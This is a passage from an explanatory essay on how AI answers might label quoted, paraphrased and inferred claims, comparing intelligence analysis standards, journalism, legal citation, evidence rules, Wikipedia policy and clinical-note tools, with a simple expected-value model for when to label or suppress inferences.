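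Two more provisions address problems that appeared in the Iraq estimate. Analysts should cite the most original source that contains the information in a usable form, which makes it harder to mistake copies of a source for independent support. ODNI also encourages a short summary of the sources as a whole, covering their weaknesses, which ones matter most to the key judgments, and where they corroborate or conflict with each other. A model could end a long answer with such a summary, so that readers could see in one place that most of the conclusions rest on Source A.

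Public readers don't get these notes. The directive requires agencies to remove sourcing information from any product before they release it to the public.

### Whether graders can tell if analysts comply

ODNI evaluates finished analysis against the standards each year and reports its findings to Congress and the agencies, so outsiders can't easily see how often analysts follow the third standard. Independent researchers have tested the more basic question of whether different graders applying the standards give the same report the same score. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, found no published test of the official scale's reliability from before 2017, ten years after the directive's first version.

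In one test, fifteen people used a scoring guide based on Directive 203 to grade 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. They had received general training and practiced together, but their individual scores still agreed poorly. Averages over groups of raters were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, however, presents evidence that ratings under the standards are at least fairly reliable, and that training can substantially improve raters' agreement with each other and with experts.

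A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If one rater's scores have a reliability of *r*, where 1 is perfect, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

> *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.4, three raters together reach 0.67 and five reach 0.77. A developer could have three model judges vote on each provenance label for the same reason. But the formula assumes the raters make independent mistakes, so the judges should be different models, preferably not all trained on similar data.

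Some critics think the standards are too elementary to improve analysis much. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), many of these critics agree with supporters that the standards are better than what came before, and that following them is necessary but not sufficient for good analysis.

### Analysis and opinion in newspapers

Journalists mark judgment at two levels. Within a news story, they attribute individual statements with phrases such as "police said" or "according to court records". An editor may also label the whole article, for example as "Analysis" or "Opinion".

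The Society of Professional Journalists, an American organization, asks its members, in a voluntary code, to label advocacy and commentary. The Editors' Code, which many British newspapers have agreed to follow, requires them to distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact. The Independent Press Standards Organisation enforces the British code and can require a newspaper to publish a correction.

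An article with a single "Analysis" label may contain thirty reported facts and four conclusions, and the reader has to work out which are which. A chatbot that puts "This answer may contain inferences" at the top of every reply would leave its readers with the same problem.

Many readers also miss these labels. In an experiment by the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin, nearly half of the participants didn't notice whether a news story had a label, and those who did notice one often couldn't recall it correctly. The labels didn't raise trust in the stories, perhaps because so many people overlooked them.

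People do not reliably tell fact from opinion without a label. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 5,035 American adults to classify short news statements as fact or opinion. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was true. Only 26% correctly classified all five factual statements, and 35% correctly classified all five opinions, compared with about 3% expected from guessing. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to classify a statement as factual when it favored their side. Readers may similarly mistake a model's unlabeled inference for something a document states if it is what they hoped to find.

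### How lawyers mark an inference in a citation

American legal writing uses labels to show how a source relates to a claim. Most lawyers and law journals follow a citation manual, *The Bluebook*, which assigns meanings to short words, called signals, that come before a citation.

| Signal | What it means |
|---|---|
| None | The cited authority states the claim directly, or is the source of the quotation |
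| *See* | The authority clearly supports the claim but doesn't state it, so the reader has to take a step of inference |
| *Cf.* | The authority supports a different claim that is similar enough to help |
| *But see* | The authority clearly supports the opposite claim |

Quotation marks separate quoted from paraphrased statements, so a lawyer can use them with the first two signals to make the same three-way distinction as "quoted", "paraphrased" and "inferred". But "*see*" covers only obvious steps. A lawyer could use it for the deduction that Dr. Okafor approved the March trial, but hardly for the claim that she knew the risks. *The Bluebook* recommends a short explanation in parentheses after "*cf.*", because the reader is unlikely to see the connection without one.

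The editors blurred this distinction in the 1996 edition, which told writers to use "*see*" even when the authority stated the claim directly. Law professors objected, and the next edition, in 2000, restored the old rule, which separated authorities that state a claim from those that only imply it.

Legal citations have an important advantage over a chatbot's because the other side's lawyers have a reason to open every source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the judge, who fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

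### What a witness may conclude

Courts sort statements from witnesses in a similar way. Three of the US Federal Rules of Evidence set the limits:

- Under Rule 602, witnesses may testify only about matters of which they have personal knowledge.
- Under Rule 701, ordinary witnesses may give an opinion if it rests on what they perceived and helps the jury, but not if it requires specialized knowledge.
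- Under Rule 702, an expert may give an opinion that rests on specialized knowledge if the side presenting the expert shows that it is more likely than not based on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A nurse who watched Dr. Okafor sign the approval could describe the signing and might be allowed to add that Dr. Okafor seemed to be in a hurry. The nurse couldn't testify that Dr. Okafor knew the risks if the only basis for this was that people who approve trials usually know them.

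The Supreme Court applied the rules for expert testimony in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, had smoked and had worked with fluid containing chemicals called PCBs. His experts testified that PCBs had contributed to his cancer and cited several studies. In some, researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses of PCBs. Another study covered workers at an Italian factory, and its researchers had not been willing to conclude that PCBs caused the lung cancer deaths they observed. The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. It held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning only by the expert's say-so.

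The experts had openly cited real studies, but there was a problematic gap between those studies and the conclusion. A label such as "inferred from A and B" can hide this kind of gap. Most checks on a model's citations would confirm that the Italian study exists and concerns PCBs and lung cancer. A judge applying *Joiner* would also ask what connects the study to the claim about this patient.

Under Rule 705, an expert may give an opinion without first stating the facts behind it, but must disclose them if asked during cross-examination. An interface that labels a claim "inferred" and shows the premise when the reader asks follows the same pattern. However, questioning the expert is part of a lawyer's job, while most readers of citations don't ask for the premise.

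### When "in my opinion" is no defense

Calling a statement an opinion doesn't always protect the writer from a lawsuit. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) concerned an Ohio sports column about a hearing that followed a brawl at a high school wrestling match. The columnist wrote that everyone at the match knew in their hearts that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied at the hearing. The column ran under the columnist's regular heading, and Ohio courts had treated it as protected opinion.

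The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts showing that Jones lied, and can do as much harm as "Jones is a liar". Evidence could prove or disprove that Milkovich had lied under oath, so his lawsuit could continue. The Court added that stating the facts behind an opinion doesn't always protect the writer, because those facts may be wrong or incomplete, or the writer may have assessed them badly. In general, though, American writers who state true and complete facts and then draw a harsh conclusion from them are much safer than writers who only hint at what they know.

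A label on a model's inference should meet the same standard. "Inferred: Dr. Okafor ignored the risks" suggests that the sources contain some evidence that she did. If the label also lists the passages and the premise behind the inference, the reader can see that the passages contain only a signature.

A general warning may protect a developer in court more than it helps readers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it wrote that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The complaint didn't mention him. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about possible errors meant that a reader in the journalist's position wouldn't reasonably have taken the output as fact. The journalist had looked into the claim and never published it. Most evidence suggests that general warnings do little to help other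 readers find errors.

### Who checks the label, and what a false one costs

In each profession, the person who writes a statement also labels it, as a model does. The professions differ from a model mainly in what happens after the labeling.

| Who applies the label | Who checks it | What a false label can cost | Equivalent for a model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Managers, other agencies, ODNI's graders | A poor evaluation, and a public inquiry after a major failure | A grader that reads the same sources, if the developer adds one |
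| Journalist or editor | Other editors, and a regulator in some countries | A correction or a libel suit | Usually none before the reader sees the answer |
| Lawyer citing an authority | Opposing lawyers and the judge | Lost credibility, and fines for serious cases | None, unless the reader has a reason to open the sources |
| Expert witness | The judge, then a lawyer in cross-examination | Exclusion of the opinion | Follow-up questions, which the same model answers |

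The checks on people often fail. The Senate Intelligence Committee learned that managers who approved intelligence analysis often hadn't read the reports behind it, and that work by senior analysts might get little more than an edit. The Iraq estimate was approved less than three weeks after its official start, without the usual review by outside experts. A senior official told the committee's staff that outside reviewers would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody disagreed.

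A program that checks a model's labels has an advantage over those managers because it can compare every sentence in every answer with every source the model received. But it can share the writer's assumptions, as the outside reviewers would have. The courts' use of an opponent may be the most useful practice to copy. A developer could give a second model the sources and the answer, reward it for each mislabeled sentence it finds, and deduct points for each sentence it wrongly flags.

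The penalties for mislabeling are harder to copy. A lawyer who omits the citation signal before an authority that only hints at the claim risks embarrassment in front of a judge who will also see the lawyer's next brief. A model loses nothing when a reader discovers a false label, unless the developer records the mistake and uses it in training. The developer can lose customers or a lawsuit, but that puts pressure on the whole product, not on the choice between "paraphrased" and "inferred" in one sentence.

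Official bodies have begun to apply their rules to AI output, though not to each sentence. According to Federal News Network, ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI. The AI service is therefore a source for the analyst to cite, and the analyst is still responsible for separating information from judgment.

In August 2025, the federal courts' rulemakers published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. A judge would have to find that the output was based on sufficient facts and on a reliable method, reliably applied. The rule would cover only evidence in federal court, so it would not protect someone who reads a model's answer at work.

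## When to label an inference and when to suppress it

An intelligence analyst may state a conclusion that no report contains, as long as the wording shows that it is a judgment. Wikipedia editors aren't allowed to add such conclusions to articles, even if they clearly label them. Each rule suits the work it governs, and a developer deciding whether to label or suppress a model's inferences likewise has to consider who will read the answer and how much a wrong inference would harm them.

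### Wikipedia's rule against combining sources

Wikipedia's no original research policy tells editors not to combine sources, or parts of one source, to reach or imply a conclusion unless a reliable source has published the same argument about the article's topic. Taken literally, the rule would keep "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial" out of an article, even though Sources A and B entail it.

The word "imply" matters because a text can suggest a conclusion without stating it. In the policy's example, one editor mentions the United Nations' goal of keeping the peace and adds "but since its creation there have been 160 wars", which implies that the UN has failed. Another editor uses the same facts but writes "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars", which implies that it has succeeded, even though both halves of each sentence could have a good source. A system can also imply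 a conclusion just by printing two quotations side by side.

The policy also blocks careful arguments. In a case based on a real article, Smith accuses Jones of plagiarism for copying references from someone else's book, and Jones replies that this is acceptable. The article may report both statements, but it may not add the definition of plagiarism from a Harvard writing manual, which would suggest that Jones is innocent, unless a reliable source has already applied the manual to this dispute.

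Several kinds of rewriting are exempt:

- paraphrase, faithful translation and transcription;
- straightforward readings of maps, charts and tables;
- routine calculations, such as adding numbers or working out a person's age, if editors agree that the result is correct and meaningful.

Wikipedia's page on combining sources also says that a compound sentence can rest on several sources, even if none contains all of it. So an editor may calculate that George Harrison was 25 when his album came out, but may not write the equally certain sentence about Dr. Okafor.

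Even arithmetic can depend on a doubtful premise. In a case on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard (archive 40), an editor took the percentage of Austro-Hungarian First World War casualties on each front from one source and multiplied those percentages by totals from elsewhere. Somebody asked whether this was original research. Anyone can check the multiplication, but the result depends on both sources having counted casualties in the same way, and the policy warns against comparing statistics that come from different methods.

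### Why editors forbid it

In an example from Wiki Education's *No original research*, a training page for new editors, a government report shows that a factory near a river was fined in 2003 for dumping hazardous waste, and an ecology journal notes that an endangered frog species in the river went extinct that year. An editor may not write that the pollution contributed to the extinction unless another source confirms it, because "you can never know what you don't know".

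The danger of missing evidence is a good reason to suppress the claim about the frogs, but a weak reason to suppress a deduction. A third document might show that a disease killed the frogs, and both original sources would still be true. But a new document could overturn "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial" only by showing that Source A or Source B was wrong, or that "Harwick" meant somewhere else. The danger is therefore greatest for claims about causes, generalizations, and guesses about what people knew.

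Wikipedia's second reason is neutrality, since the rule limits how far editors can present their own views. An editor free to draw conclusions on a disputed subject could build a one-sided case entirely out of true statements. The same concern applies to models, because they choose which passages to combine and what to conclude from them.

Some editors find the rule too strict. One complained in the noticeboard's archive 19 that if stating a simple truth counted as synthesis, Wikipedia could be nothing but "a collection of quotes". Another replied that Wikipedia is meant to summarize what published people have said. Editors can also tag a suspect sentence instead of removing it. One such tag is meant to prompt the writer to find a published source for the argument, according to a copy of its instructions in Capipedia's *Template:Synthesis inline/doc*. The tag is somewhat like a provenance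 label, but it is temporary.

The policy doesn't apply to talk pages, where editors discuss an article. A chatbot's answer resembles a talk page in that the reader can ask for the reasoning and dispute it. An encyclopedia article has many readers and no single author to question, so its editors have more reason to leave inferences out.

English Wikipedia now goes much further for text that models write. On March 20, 2026, its editors accepted a policy against using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with some exceptions (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The vote was 40 to 2 (Information Age, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*). The policy's stated reason is that such text often violates Wikipedia's core content rules, and administrators had been receiving more and more reports about it. Labels would have been little help to editors who already had too much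 text to check.

### Systems that print passages word for word

Some systems for health and legal text are stricter than Wikipedia and avoid paraphrase too. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that answers questions from clinical notes. A model or a trained classifier first picks out the relevant sentences. A language model then drafts an answer template, and the system fills it with those sentences, word for word.

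KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG* describes the resulting answers as consisting entirely of exact passages. But the template can also add meaning. If a model wrote the heading "Why the operation was delayed" above a sentence that records a fever, it would be adding the claim that the fever caused the delay.

A chatbot for Canadian air passengers breaks a complaint into simple search queries and shows the most relevant passages from the regulations, along with the queries and links to the documents. This avoids invented rules but leaves passengers to work out whether the rules cover their own cancelled flight, which is probably what they wanted to know.

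Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a less strict design that he and his colleagues developed for healthcare at the engineering company Invetech. The program divides the source material into paragraph-sized sections and gives each one a unique reference. The model's answer includes the references of the sections to quote. The program discards any quotation the model typed, looks up the original text by its reference, and prints it in a blue box. The model's summary appears outside the box on a white background.

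The blue box therefore marks text as quoted, and everything outside it is unlabeled model prose. Willison pointed out in May 2024 that the model may still choose misleading quotations or make up details in the text around them.

Yeung reports a preliminary test on 60 questions. Hallucinations outside the box fell from 12% with an ordinary system to 2% with this one, and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88%. If the percentages refer to answers, the number of faulty answers fell from about seven to one, which could still be due to chance. The developers also ran the test themselves on unpublished data. Still, the results suggest that a system can quote the evidence without making the accompanying summary worse.

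### Grading inferences in clinical notes

Other medical tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. Abridge, which sells one of these tools, explains in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* how it grades each claim in a draft against the transcript.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | The transcript fully and explicitly states the claim |
| Reasonable inference | The transcript doesn't state the claim, but most clinicians would confidently infer it |
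| Questionable inference | The claim is plausible, but so are other readings |
| Unmentioned | Nothing in the transcript supports the claim |
| Contradiction | The transcript conflicts with the claim |

Abridge gives the example of a conversation about continuing a patient's metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. Nobody says "diabetes", but the note mentions it, and Abridge calls this a reasonable inference. The inference depends on the premise that doctors prescribe metformin for diabetes, which is usually true, though they also prescribe it for prediabetes.

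A second scale rates how much harm an unsupported claim could do if left uncorrected. A claim is "major" if most clinicians would expect it to worsen care or see a real chance of substantial harm, "moderate" if some harm is plausible, and "minimal" if it would make little or no difference. Provenance labels have no equivalent scale.

Abridge uses its grades as internal guidelines, in effect labeling claims to decide which to suppress. One model looks for unsupported claims in the draft and explains its verdicts. A second system then corrects each claim, deletes it or dismisses the warning as a false alarm. The clinician reviews the result with a feature that links each summary to its evidence, but Abridge doesn't say that the clinician sees the grades.

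Abridge reports that its system caught 97% of the unsupported claims in one of its own test sets, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. The company doesn't report how many sound claims the system flagged by mistake, and a checker that flagged every sentence would catch 100%.

Inference is less risky in this setting because the clinician was in the room and can quickly spot a wrong diagnosis. The next doctor to open the record wasn't there and will read an unlabeled "diabetes" as something the patient or clinician said. Any model that later uses the note as a source will treat it the same way.

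### What a labeled inference is worth

A simple calculation shows how the stakes affect the choice. (All the numbers in it are invented.) Suppose a model can either state an inference with a label or leave it out. Let *p* be the chance that the inference is right. Let *r*₁ be the rate at which readers rely on labeled inferences that are right, and *r*₂ the rate for wrong ones. Relying on a right inference brings a benefit *V*, and relying on a wrong one causes a loss *L*. The expected value of labeling is

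> *p* × *r*₁ × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *r*₂ × *L*

If leaving the inference out is worth zero, labeling it is better whenever the value of labeling is positive. With *p* = 0.9, *r*₁ = 0.8, *r*₂ = 0.6 and *V* = 1, that value is 0.72 − 0.06 × *L*, so labeling is better if the loss from a mistake, *L*, is less than 12 times the value of a right answer, *V*.

The break-even loss depends heavily on *p*, rising from about 3 when the inference has a 70% chance of being right to 132 when it has a 99% chance. It also rises if labels help readers spot mistakes. Cutting *r*₂ from 0.6 to 0.3 doubles it to 24.

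However, silence is rarely worth zero. Readers who see the quotations will often draw a conclusion themselves, and it may be a worse one. Let *s*₁ be the rate at which they reach and rely on the right conclusion unaided when the model's inference would have been right. Let *s*₂ be the rate at which they reach and rely on the wrong one when the model's inference would have been wrong. Labeling then beats quotation when

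> *p* × (*r*₁ − *s*₁) × *V* > (1 − *p*) × (*r*₂ − *s*₂) × *L*

With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even loss varies widely:

| Readers who see only the quotations | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Labeling is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw no conclusion | 0 | 0 | *L* is below 12 |
| Often reach the right conclusion and seldom the wrong one | 0.5 | 0.3 | *L* is below 9 |
| Reach the wrong conclusion more readily than the right one | 0.4 | 0.5 | *L* is below 36 |
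| Reach the wrong conclusion as often as they would accept it from the model | 0.4 | 0.6 | Always |

Suppression looks best for careful readers who can combine the passages on their own. It does little good if readers would make the same mistake without the model. Someone who sees the factory's fine and the extinction of the frogs quoted together will probably conclude that the factory killed the frogs. A sentence labeled "inferred, assuming that nothing else killed the frogs" might make that reader less sure, in which case labeling would reduce the harm from wrong conclusions. Nobody appears to have measured *s*₁ and *s*₂ for people who read quotations without a conclusion.

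The calculation leaves out the time readers spend checking, and it treats every wrong inference as equally harmful. Abridge's support grade is a rough estimate of *p*, and its severity grade is a rough estimate of *L*.

### Designs between the two policies

Developers can combine the policies in several ways.

**A confidence floor.** The system states an inference only if its estimated chance of being right is high enough. Rearranging the first formula gives the floor:

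> *p* > *r*₂*L* ÷ (*r*₁*V* + *r*₂*L*)

With the same reliance rates, the floor is 43% when *L* = 1, 90% when *L* = 12 and 97% when *L* = 50. One floor for a whole product would therefore be too strict for some questions and too lax for others. A floor also depends on trustworthy estimates, so developers have to check that about 90% of the inferences rated 90% likely turn out right. When an inference falls below the floor, the system should still show the passages, or the reader may conclude that the sources contain nothing relevant.

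The system can show the premises beside the conclusion by printing the quotations from A and B next to "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial". Yeung's instructions similarly require the model to quote whole sections and add a plain English summary. This works well for deductions from a few short passages, because everything needed to check them is on the screen. It works less well for the frog example, because the problem there is a document the system didn't retrieve.

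**Deductions without the model's own knowledge.** Yeung's instructions also tell the model to use the reference information and not its prior knowledge. Such a rule makes sense because readers can check a deduction against the supplied text, but not a remembered fact. The rule is hard to enforce because a model may still answer from memory, as GPT-4 did with Elaine Stritch's name, and ordinary deductions often need a background fact. A program could flag any name, number or technical term that appears in the answer but not in the sources. This would catch Stritch's name but not a remembered rule about how trials work.

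A switch could offer users "quotations only", "deductions" and "all inferences", but they would have to choose before knowing what the strict setting hides. It would be better to keep the setting visible and print a line such as "2 inferences hidden", so that users can open the inferences after reading the quotations. In a hospital or law firm, the organization may want to set the limit, since it would bear many of the consequences of a mistake.

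### The best objection to each policy

The main objection to suppression is that readers then make the inferences themselves, and no program can check those inferences and no colleague can see them. Defenders can reply that readers know the conclusion is their own and won't attribute it to a source. Readers may also know things that the model doesn't. Abridge acknowledges that the correct note can depend on clinical judgments that nobody spoke aloud. This reply is convincing for a doctor reading two lines of a guideline, but much less so for a passenger reading airline regulations for the first time.

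The main objection to labeling is that models often get the labels wrong. GPT-4o, for example, mistook almost half of the inferences in TROVE for compression. But any form of suppression that allows paraphrase has the same problem, because a system has to recognize an inference to remove it. A system that relied on GPT-4o would have left in the inferences it mistook for compression. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument for printing passages word for word than for suppression that allows paraphrase.

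Labeling still has the disadvantage of encouraging the model to infer more. Suppose a model presents one in five of its inferences as paraphrases. If it is allowed to infer and makes 30 inferences, it will present 6 as paraphrases, while a model told to avoid inferences might make 10 and present 2 that way.

### Matching the policy to the use

| Use | What matters most | Policy that fits |
|---|---|---|
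| Public reference article | Many readers, disputed subjects and no author to question | Suppression, with exceptions for arithmetic and simple deductions |
| Wording of a clinical guideline or a drug dose | A small change of wording can do harm | Passages printed word for word |
| A passenger's or tenant's rights | The reader has to apply a rule to their own case | The rule quoted, then a labeled conclusion with its premise |
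| Draft of a clinical note | The reader was present and will review the draft | Labeled inferences, with the labels kept in the final record |
| An analyst's review of many reports | The conclusions are the reason for the work | Labeled inferences, with any doubtful premise written out |

For the passenger, the answer might quote the regulation and then add "Inferred: you are probably owed compensation, assuming the airline caused the delay." Stating the assumption shows the passenger what to find out next, which might not be clear from the regulation alone.

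The uses in the table can occur in the same conversation. A nurse may ask for the maximum dose of a drug and then ask which of two guidelines is stricter. The first answer should be a quotation, but the second needs a comparison that neither guideline makes, so the system has to choose a policy for each question.
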